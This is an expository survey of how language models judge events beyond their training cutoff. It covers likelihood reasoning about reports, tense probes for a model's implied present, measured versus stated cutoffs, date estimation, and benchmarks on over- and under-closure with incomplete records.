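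Training data may cover an event poorly even if it happened years before the cutoff. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models scored lower on French trivia questions about recent periods, especially the 2000s to the 2020s, than on those about older history, though the drop was smaller for several of the larger models. One suggested reason is that training data represents news and media events less consistently. The questions about recent decades also included more popular culture, one of the models' weakest subjects, so date may not fully explain the drop.

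*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on 557 facts from Wikidata and found that they recognized entities better when more language editions of Wikipedia had an article on them (a correlation of 0.50). Page views predicted recognition even better. But fame helped much more with names than with dates such as a founding year, apparently because each fact needs enough mentions of its own. This fits Collins's distinction between the importance of Kissinger and the importance of his height. A model that knows a lot about a university may still have no record of something that happened there.

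*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognize people's names, cites earlier findings that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of popularity, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Its own results show that recognition also depends on the model. Models with later cutoffs recognized more people in every group, including one with Geoffrey Hinton, who was well known before any of the cutoffs. The paper attributes this to newer models being more capable and more willing to commit to an answer.

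One of Collins's interviews shows the effect of region. Asked whether the Nile is longer than the Mekong, a man said he thought so, partly because a book on rivers he had read in junior high included the Nile and the Amazon but not the Mekong. Then he hesitated, because the omission "could be just an American view". His doubt was reasonable, since the Mekong is more than 4,000 kilometers long. Models have a similar bias. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that page views predict recognition so well because they approximate how much a subject is discussed in English, the dominant language in training text.

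A model may have seen an event in training and still be unable to recall it, as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes. The paper used questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, selected the events, which favored those that modern models know. Tests built this way will tend to overstate coverage of ordinary events.

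An old date is not enough to justify a "no". Suppose someone asks a model released in 2026 whether a small town in Laos appointed a new deputy mayor in March 2015. The model's coverage may be 0.02 here too, so if it has no record of the appointment, it should answer "unknown", as it should for most events after its cutoff.

### When a report arrives

A model often has more to go on than its own silence, because the user has pasted an article or a search has returned one. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio $L$, the number of times more likely the report would be if the event had happened than if it had not. If a report like this one would appear in 90% of cases when the event is real and in 0.09% when it is not, then $L = 1000$. It is simplest to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

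$$\text{odds after the report} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times (1-c) \times L$$

For a surprising event with $p = 0.01$, this gives the following probabilities:

| Coverage $c$ | No report | $L = 10$ | $L = 100$ | $L = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A model should therefore treat equally good articles differently depending on whether the events they report fall before or after its cutoff. If a model with a September 2024 cutoff reads that US forces seized a president in January 2020, and has never come across this before, it should still think the story more likely false than true. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) discusses coverage as a reason to dismiss surprising claims, and the reason is a good one here. If the article gives the date as January 2026, the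 model should believe it, with a probability of about 0.91. A report of the 2020 event would have to be about twenty times as strong to justify the same belief. Strong enough evidence can still overcome high coverage, as when several reputable outlets independently confirm an old event that the model had missed.

Multiplying by $L$ assumes that the report and the model's memory are independent given whether the event happened. This assumption is often wrong, because an old event too obscure to appear in the training data may also have few reports, and someone who forges an article may choose a date that the model cannot check.

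### Doubt and denial

Many startling claims are hoaxes, and a model that rejected every one of them might be right more often than wrong. The formula accounts for this through $p$ and $L$. If convincing fakes become a hundred times more common, the article with $L = 1000$ now has $L = 10$, and belief in the surprising post-cutoff event falls from 0.91 to 0.09. Strong doubt is then justified, but almost none of it comes from the missing record, because the result would still be 0.09 if coverage were exactly zero. The model can reply that the claim would be surprising, that fakes of this kind are common, and that its own information ends too early to settle the matter. A suspected hoax is also a good reason to run a search, which is the opposite of what Perplexity's system did with the Maduro question.

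Even when $p$ is 0.01 and no report has arrived, a model has at least one reason not to flatly deny the event, although people often assert things they are 99% sure of. Somebody has just asked about the event, and people tend to ask because they have seen something about it. If the question is ten times more likely when the event is real, the probability rises to about 9%, and if it is a hundred times more likely, to about 50%.

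Another reason is that the model's weights, and therefore its answer, would be the same whether or not the event had happened, so the answer gives the user no information about it. Yet "that didn't happen" sounds as if it comes from someone in a position to know, which the model is not for events after its cutoff. "That would surprise me, and I have no information after September 2024" expresses the same low prior without implying that the model would know.

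A model that denies an event also responds badly to new evidence. If it gives the event a 1% chance, one good article can raise that to 91%. If it treats the event as certainly false, the odds start at zero and stay there, whatever likelihood ratio $L$ they are multiplied by. The model can then explain the article only by calling it fake, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's.

A model is right to flatly reject some claims about the period after its cutoff, because they conflict with facts that later events cannot change. For example, a model whose training data includes Queen Elizabeth II's death in 2022 can say with confidence that she did not open Parliament in 2026.

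Silence is equally poor support for believing a claim. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine a staff picnic whose organizer reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This means Smith is coming if everybody has replied, but it is worthless as evidence if nobody has. A model makes the same mistake as someone who expects Smith before any replies have arrived when it accepts a claim dated after its cutoff because nothing in its training contradicts it. Its training text could not have contained news from 2026 or a debunking of a hoax from that year. A recent date removes one reason to disbelieve a claim, but any reason to believe it has to come from the report itself or from what was already likely. For a surprising event and a report with $L = 10$, the resulting probability is 9%.

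## What models know about their own cutoff and the current date

A language model needs both its training cutoff and today's date to judge what a gap in its knowledge means. Its weights don't reliably encode either. It has to infer the cutoff from its training text and guess today's date unless someone supplies it.

### No clock, and a thin last stretch

A language model has no internal clock, unlike a laptop, which keeps time even while it is off. The model's output depends only on its weights and the text it receives, so the same prompt produces the same probabilities for the next word on release day and two years later. Its output can reflect the passage of time only if the text it receives changes.

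A model's cutoff is hard to infer from its training text because people keep writing about an event for years. A presidential election produces a burst of news, then court rulings, memoirs, histories and passing mentions in articles about the next election. If the training text ends a month after the vote, it includes only the early news coverage. The last months before any cutoff have the least text per event, so they will look in the training data like a period in which little happened.

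The year mentioned most often in a model's training data can be much earlier than the year the data end. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo2, an open model whose data end in 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the main pretraining data and 2010 in the smaller, higher-quality set used after it. A model that assumed the most common year was the present would be off by more than a decade.

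Anthropic publishes two dates for some models, which acknowledges that training data are thin for the last months before the cutoff. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Claude Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025. *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic documentation page that compares several models, lists Haiku's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as February 2025, five months earlier. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. It would be surprising if the model were as reliable about June 2026 as about June 2025, though Anthropic may have found a way to gather more text about recent months.

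### Old text in new data

The gap between a model's stated cutoff and the period whose text it predicts best can be much wider than five months. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

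For three model families trained on the Pile, a public collection, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fit versions from 2019 best.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training data why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and a new crawl picks up a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years before. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicate documents misses near-duplicates, so versions of an article that differ by a few edits all stay in, and many old versions together outweigh a single new one. The developers of the model FalconRW left out every page from wikipedia.org, but it still matched the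 Wikipedia of about January 2020 best, because it had learned from copies on other sites.

A model can know about events after its effective cutoff. RedPajama, for example, fits 2019 best but may well have picked up facts from 2022. The danger is mostly stale answers, such as last year's tax rules from a model whose stated cutoff is this year. A single date can also be a poor description of what a model knows. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's description of its model of that name, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

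### The year in the grammar

Van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to determine which year a model with no clock treats as the present, without asking it. They gave models the opening "In 1960 there", varying the year, and looked at which verb was likely to come next. The likely verb is "was" or "were" for 1960 and "will" or "is" for 2040. The first year for which the past-tense forms are less likely than the others is the year that the model's grammar treats as the present.

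They ran this probe on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. On average, the tense-implied year was within about 10 months of the training cutoff. The perplexity method's estimates for the same models were off by 2.71 years, but the comparison is a little unfair because Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the best-fitting version of a resource, not the end of the data. A variant of the probe that adds a month did slightly better on average, but it placed the present for one version of OLMo2 in January 2029, five years too late.

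In the yearly probe, the implied year was earlier than the cutoff year for eight of the 13 models, the same for four and later for one. Sparse coverage of the final months before the cutoff would produce this bias toward earlier years, since training data contain many sentences that look back on 2015 and few that look back on the year in which the data end.

Asking the model directly gives much less orderly results before post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as a request to continue a story about the current year. They tested two sizes of OLMo2, each at two points in pretraining, and the average answers fell between 2011 and 2016. In the worst case, answers varied by about 15 years across prompts. After the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations, every prompt that produced a year produced 2023.

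To find out why the model answered 2023, the researchers changed the example conversations. When they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, it answered 2223. The examples therefore teach the model to give one consistent answer, and the years in them determine which one. This process doesn't account for the time between training and use, so a model that isn't told the date will name a year close to its cutoff.

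### Changing the year

An operator can put the date in the system prompt. To test the effect, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a small version of OLMo2 on examples with a year in the system prompt, then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years and weight editing, which alters selected weights to change one fact or association, and tested both on eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

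| Method | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Target year in the system prompt | exact for 94.6% of 351 targets | exact for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | within one year for all eight targets | exact for one of eight |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | exact for all eight | stays between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense | stays at 2022 or 2023 | within six years for all eight |

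No method changed both the tense the model used and the year it stated. Measurements inside the model suggest why. The tense depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, located at the year in the prompt and present through most of the layers, much like the mechanism by which models recall that Paris is in France. The researchers found no comparable location for the year the model states. The words and layers that mattered for it changed with the wording of the question.

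The 1.7% success rate understates how well the prompt works for ordinary use. It amounts to six of the 351 target years. The tense-implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes must be among those twelve years. Within a few years of the cutoff, the prompt therefore moved the tense to the right year about half the time. Chatbot operators don't need target years like 1950 and 2200, for which the prompt failed.

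Other models also vary a lot. When the prompt gave the year, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights stated it correctly every time, but their tense matched the year in only about 1% of cases. The version with 27 billion weights matched it in 53%. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the year correctly for only 30% of targets.

Repeating a date from the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat that date as the present. Gemini 3 had the right date in its system prompt when it treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction. But the tense probe measures which tense a model habitually uses, and nobody has shown that this habit causes a model to dismiss a news article. A model might well write "in 2027 there will" and still reason correctly about 2027 when the question calls for it.

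### Three cutoffs for one model

Users who want to know when a model's knowledge ends can read the developer's documentation, ask the model, or test it. *LLMLagBench* did all three for 35 models. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the reported event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average grade dropped sharply.

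| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured drops | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
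| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. When asked, 17 of those models gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Sparse training data from the last months before the cutoff could explain part of this, but not the answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that reported a cutoff almost three years too early. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenChat 3.5 both gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Some models have probably learned to give this date from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. If so, their answer doesn't depend on when their own training data ends.

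Reporting an early cutoff does not make a model cautious about later events. GPT-OSS-120B put its cutoff in 2021 but attempted two thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, with poor results. The share of questions that models declined to answer ranged from 13% to 99% across models, even though the prompt explicitly offered "I don't know" as an answer, which ordinary users do not do.

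Some of the measured dates may not be real cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such a pattern may reflect separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop at either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in web text that all the companies use, would better explain the shared dates. The later drops differ from model to model, so they are more believable as cutoffs.

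The benchmark paper describes a possible grading error that is itself a closed-world mistake. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Asked for the date of his death, a model might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", and the grader might accept this as reasonable. The reply is reasonable only if the model's training data extends into 2025. A model with an earlier cutoff would be inferring that Foreman is alive from the absence of an obituary that could not have been in its training data.

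What a model is told about its cutoff can also change how it answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test of a GPT-4o version from August 2024. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When a system prompt moved its supposed knowledge cutoff by a month, to November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November in San Francisco. The paper notes that the model could have guessed the day, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Even if it guessed, it could have given a useful answer the first time, and its claim about the public record was misleading.

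### Claiming to know and knowing

The newest of these tests, from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares what models can answer with what they claim to know, fact by fact. Its benchmark, FinDendro, is built from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026: month-end share prices, Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and monthly statistics such as inflation. The researchers wanted to check whether investors can test a trading model on past data without the model already knowing what happened.

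For each statistic or price, one prompt asked the model to pick the right value from four. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission that it was a guess. Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so the researchers measured knowledge only on facts where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer. They also adjusted the scoring of Federal Reserve decisions, because most of them leave the rate unchanged. This left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

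OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% of these right. It claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts, but it was right on 61% of the ones it said it didn't know. For example, it picked the correct closing price for Intel in January 2021, $55.51, but labeled the answer a guess. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where it got 59% right but claimed to know 5%.

Some of this is ordinary caution. Recognizing a price among four options is easier than recalling it, and a person who felt 60% sure of a share price from years ago might also tick "I do not know". But a single "I don't know" from GPT-5 is of little use on its own as an indicator of the cutoff, because the model disclaimed 46% of the facts from the period it knew and practically all of the facts after it.

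One OpenAI model's claims about what it knew were accurate in their overall pattern. Both its knowledge and its claims ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches the cutoff OpenAI states. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge of events through the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. The exact boundaries depend on the researchers' thresholds. Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters when they tried another setting, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the one-quarter figure is less reliable.

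A gap like Llama's is more likely to lead to over-closure than GPT-5's underclaiming, because the model claims to know a period from which it has retained almost nothing. Qian and colleagues tested only whether Llama claims to know numbers from those quarters, not whether it also denies events from them.

Results for Llama 3.3 also show why a single measured cutoff is not enough. Its last sharp drop came in September 2023 on news questions and more than two years earlier on financial figures. The two benchmarks use different thresholds, but a model can easily learn that a war began in 2022 without retaining the mortgage rate for the month it began.

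Qian and colleagues also tried telling models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the one they were asked about. GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%. So a date in the prompt mostly changed how the models described their answers. However, these dates were in the past, which meant the models were being asked to ignore things they knew. A chatbot usually needs to be told that the present is later than its training cutoff.

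### Estimating today's date

A model that receives no date can still make a sensible estimate:

> today's date ≈ training cutoff + time from cutoff to release + time since release

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, after post-training, models stated years close to their cutoff, which amounts to setting the last two terms to zero. Developers' documentation gives a good idea of how large those terms are.

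Anthropic lists cutoffs and release dates for Claude Fable 5.1 and, on separate pages, for *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a cutoff, but AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* adds the day the model launched on Amazon's cloud service. Google's *Gemini models* gives the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, we use the date in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its model descriptions, as a proxy for the release date. Where a developer names only a month, we measure the lag below from the end of that month.

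| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 9.6 |

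The median lag is a little over four months. AWS will keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least 8 September 2027, and Anthropic makes the same one-year commitment for the three Claude models in the table. If questions arrive evenly over the year after release, the average question comes six months after release.

Suppose a model has no date in its prompt and its knowledge becomes sparse in early 2026. It could reason as follows:

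1. The last months before a cutoff are always thin, so the training text probably runs a few months past the point where it seems to fade. Put the cutoff at the end of April 2026.
2. Add four months for the lag. The release was probably around the end of August 2026.
3. Add six months for use. The best single guess for today is the end of February 2027.

If the model is used evenly from September 2026 to August 2027, four of those twelve months fall in 2026 and eight in 2027, so the probability that the current year is 2027 is about two thirds. The model has no training text from 2027, and if it gives its cutoff year as the current year, it will be wrong more often than right.

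The same estimate works for Karpathy's session with Gemini 3. Adding ten months to a cutoff at the end of January 2025 gives the end of November 2025, and the session took place on 17 November. The close match is luck, since the real lag was nearly ten months and the model was not yet on general release. But even a rough estimate would have made November 2025 an unsurprising date, so the model would have needed other evidence to justify calling the articles Karpathy supplied fake.

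Six months is the least certain of the numbers. People move to new models quickly, and this heavy early use makes the average date of use earlier. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended Opus 5.5 for most work, and Anthropic (2026) gives September as its release month, about two months after Opus 5 came out. But some people keep using old models, which makes the average later. Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reliable cutoff of February 2025, was still in Anthropic's main comparison table after Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, and anyone can keep running a model with downloadable weights indefinitely.

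The lag between training cutoff and release also changes over time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* observed in 2025 that cutoffs were getting closer to release dates, and a lag of two months is now possible. A model learns about release lags from text about its predecessors, so it may add too much time to its cutoff when estimating the current date. Overestimating by a few months does less harm than assuming that no time has passed.

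An estimate like this is only a starting point, and a date in the system prompt should normally replace it. Other text can also shift the estimate. For example, an article dated June 2027 is evidence about today's date as well as the event it describes, because nobody can paste in a genuine article before it is published. The estimate also helps a model check what users say about the date. A model with an April 2026 cutoff has no reason to dispute a user's unsupported claim that it is now 2027, but if the user says it is 2041, the model should ask why it is still running after so long, though this is possible.

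## Whether models can tell a complete record from an incomplete one

A model that knows its cutoff and today's date still has to recognize that its record is incomplete. Two benchmarks from 2026 test a simpler version of this judgment. They put a short record in the prompt, so that the answer doesn't depend on what the model remembers, and vary how complete the record is. The models were too quick to answer "no" in one benchmark, and most of them were too quick to answer "unknown" in the other.

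### The same list from three sources

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, introduce their benchmark, CROWN-QA, with a question about an invented conference. Did any paper at MLConf 2024, in any track, have "calibrated retrieval" in its title? The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles stay the same, but the prompt gives one of three sources for them:

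| Source of the list | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | unknown |
| Official title index for the whole conference | no |
| Official title index for the main track | unknown |

The main-track index has no gaps, but it doesn't cover the question, because the paper could have been in another track.

Most of the benchmark consists of 2,500 pairs of invented records from five fields, including grant eligibility and drug safety. Both members of a pair have the same question and the same facts, and neither mentions the thing the question asks about. One record is complete for the question, so the correct answer is "no". The other is either partial or complete only for something else, so the correct answer is "unknown". Min and colleagues measure two error rates:

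$$\text{over-closure rate} = P(\text{model answers "no"} \mid \text{only "unknown" is justified})$$

$$\text{under-closure rate} = P(\text{model answers "unknown"} \mid \text{"no" is justified})$$

A model can reduce either rate to zero by giving the same answer every time. The researchers therefore also count the pairs in which a model gets both members right. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

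With a prompt that didn't explain when a "no" is justified, the over-closure rate was 37.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for Google's Gemma-4-12B. Under-closure was lower for all three, at 21.6%, 11.8% and 0.9%. Gemma got 23.2% of pairs right, slightly worse than guessing.

### Incompleteness that is only implied

Some of the records are explicitly labeled as complete or partial, while others only name a type of source. In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the record lists three other titles. The list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings in one version and from the "highlights digest" in the other. A highlights digest leaves papers out, so a title's absence from it doesn't show that the paper wasn't published.

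The models mostly answered "no" to both versions. Under the plain prompt and three more elaborate ones, they answered correctly for 82 to 100% of the complete sources of this kind but only 0 to 28% of the partial ones. With the plain prompt, Gemma never gave the correct answer, "unknown", for a partial source. The correct answers come from the benchmark's design, not human annotators, so it is unclear how often a careful reader would miss the same hint.

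One of the elaborate prompts asked models to write down what the question covers, what the record covers, and whether the record covers everything the question does. When the final judgment was wrong, the model had most often described the question correctly and made its first mistake in describing the record (45 to 72% of errors, depending on the model).

The models did better when the source was complete but covered something other than what the question asked about, like the main-track index. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both members of 68% of the pairs with a partial record, compared with 13% of the pairs with a complete but mismatched record.

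Models show the same difference with real documents. Min and colleagues used the published proceedings of language-technology conferences to build questions that each covered two collections of papers. With a prompt that explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" 98% of the time when it saw the full index of only one collection, but 28% of the time when it saw an incomplete selection of titles from both. Gemma's figures were 94% and 3%.

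The results were very different for US drug labels, which begin with a page of highlights, with a warning that the page omits some of the information needed to use the drug. Given the same prompt, the three models answered "unknown" for 85 to 100% of these pages.

### Moving errors from one side to the other

The table gives over-closure and under-closure rates on the invented records for five of the seven prompts.

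| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B (over / under) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (over / under) | Gemma-4-12B (over / under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule explained | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, and "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then review the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |

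Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors between the two sides and does not consistently remove them. This fairly describes the instructions to be cautious or to review an answer. For example, reviewing its answers made Qwen much less likely to over-close, but it then failed to say "no" in 42% of the cases where "no" was justified. On sources like the index and the digest, Qwen with review was right on 58% of the partial sources and 54% of the complete ones, but it got both members right in only 14% of pairs. Reviewing led Qwen to answer "unknown" more often without making it better at telling partial sources from complete ones.

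The conclusion understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the plain prompt, the rule plus reasoning reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku, and the three models got 68 to 80% of pairs right, up from 23 to 48%. The models still handled implied incompleteness poorly, getting 6 to 15% of the complete-and-partial pairs right when the type of source was the only clue to a record's coverage, compared with at least 95% when the record described its coverage openly.

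The effect of a prompt also depended on the documents. When the prompt explained the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the real conference proceedings, even when it had the complete indexes.

### When the prompt states the rule

Each prompt in *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states whether the closed-world, open-world or local closed-world assumption applies and lists the kinds of fact that are complete, so the model does not have to infer completeness. In one scenario, the record shows that Service F, a piece of software, has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval, but the record contains nothing about approval. The model must decide whether Service F may go into production.

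The answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption (OWA) and "false" under the closed-world assumption (CWA). The local closed-world assumption (LCWA) version lists approvals and permissions to deploy as completely recorded, so the answer is also "false". In other scenarios the list leaves out the kind of fact in question, so the LCWA answer is "unknown".

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in three versions, for 960 prompts in total. In 192 scenarios, the answer depends on the stated assumption. The other 128 are controls, in which the record alone is enough to answer the question. Because of the controls, a model that ignored the assumption and answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would still be right on 70% of all prompts. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore count how many of the 192 scenarios a model gets right in all three versions, and that model would score zero.

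| Model | All prompts | All three versions right | LCWA, correct answer "false" | LCWA, correct answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

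Three models never over-closed under the LCWA but missed between 38% and 50% of the cases where a complete record justified "false". They typically answered "unknown" even though the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete. Llama 4 Scout scored 71%, barely above what a model would score by ignoring the assumption. Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear. Size alone doesn't explain the errors, since Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral says has 128 billion weights, still missed 43% of the "false" cases.

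Models also made this mistake when they had to make decisions. In a version where models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, every model except Maverick asked for more information in 21 to 46% of the cases where the record already justified a denial.

A stated rule does not always lead models to err by answering "unknown". Another version split the evidence between a source that was complete for certain facts and a source that was partial. In 30% of the relevant cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a claim's absence from the partial source as proof that the claim was false, which is the opposite of its usual error.

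Belardinelli and colleagues also tested whether models keep up when the completeness of a record changes during a conversation. In each of 100 dialogues, the facts and the question stayed fixed over three turns:

1. No kind of fact is complete, so the answer is "unknown".
2. Every kind of fact is complete, so the answer becomes "false".
3. Only some kinds of fact are complete. In half of the dialogues these still include the one in question, so the answer should remain "false". In the other half it should return to "unknown".

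Models changed their answer almost every time they should have, but they had trouble keeping "false" in the third turn when the shorter list still covered the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly went back to "unknown" in 4% of these cases, Mistral Medium in 33%, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. Scout got exactly half of the dialogues right, the same score a model would get by answering "unknown" whenever the list gets shorter. It seems to have reacted to the change without checking what was still on the list.

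### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The two benchmarks have no model in common, so a difference between the models could explain part of the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that the prompts differ in how much the model has to infer. The prompts in *ClosureBench* state whether the record is complete, and the model only has to apply that information. A model that applies it badly, or that avoids asserting a negative, will tend to answer "unknown". A phrase like "highlights digest" only implies that the list is incomplete. A model that misses this hint will likely answer "no" because the item is not on the list.

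CROWN-QA provides some direct support for this explanation. When Min and colleagues explained the rule to Haiku and changed nothing else, Haiku's main error switched from over-closure to under-closure. Gemma's main error did not switch, so explaining the rule isn't enough for every model.

Errors in applying a stated rule seem to be disappearing in stronger models. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles with circular rules, such as "p is true if q is not" together with "q is true if p is not". The answers depend on how the reader interprets "not", and one of the four interpretations is Clark's negation as failure. When the prompt named the interpretation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every puzzle in the main test right. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation.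 The puzzles in the main test were all about the same size, so the stronger models might still make mistakes on harder ones.

### Larger models and unmarked gaps

A gap that nobody points out can still mislead larger models. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check answers that cited RFCs, internet standards many of which are replaced by later RFCs. The models saw the date each question was about, along with the title, date and abstract of both the cited RFC and a newer one. This was often enough to work out that the newer RFC had replaced the cited one.

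The researchers then deleted half the entries in a record of replacements and added a line from what remained. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught when the entry it needed had been deleted.

| Model | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", plus a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
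| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The models missed most of the outdated citations even when the entries read "no replacement recorded", which was true, instead of "in force", which was false for these documents. They treated an empty entry as stronger evidence than the two documents they were given.

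A warning that the record might omit replacements undid most of the damage for three of the four models, but it also brought back their earlier false alarms. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. It flagged none when given the record and 8 again when the warning was added, even though the record was right about all 48. The models seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, without assessing each case separately.

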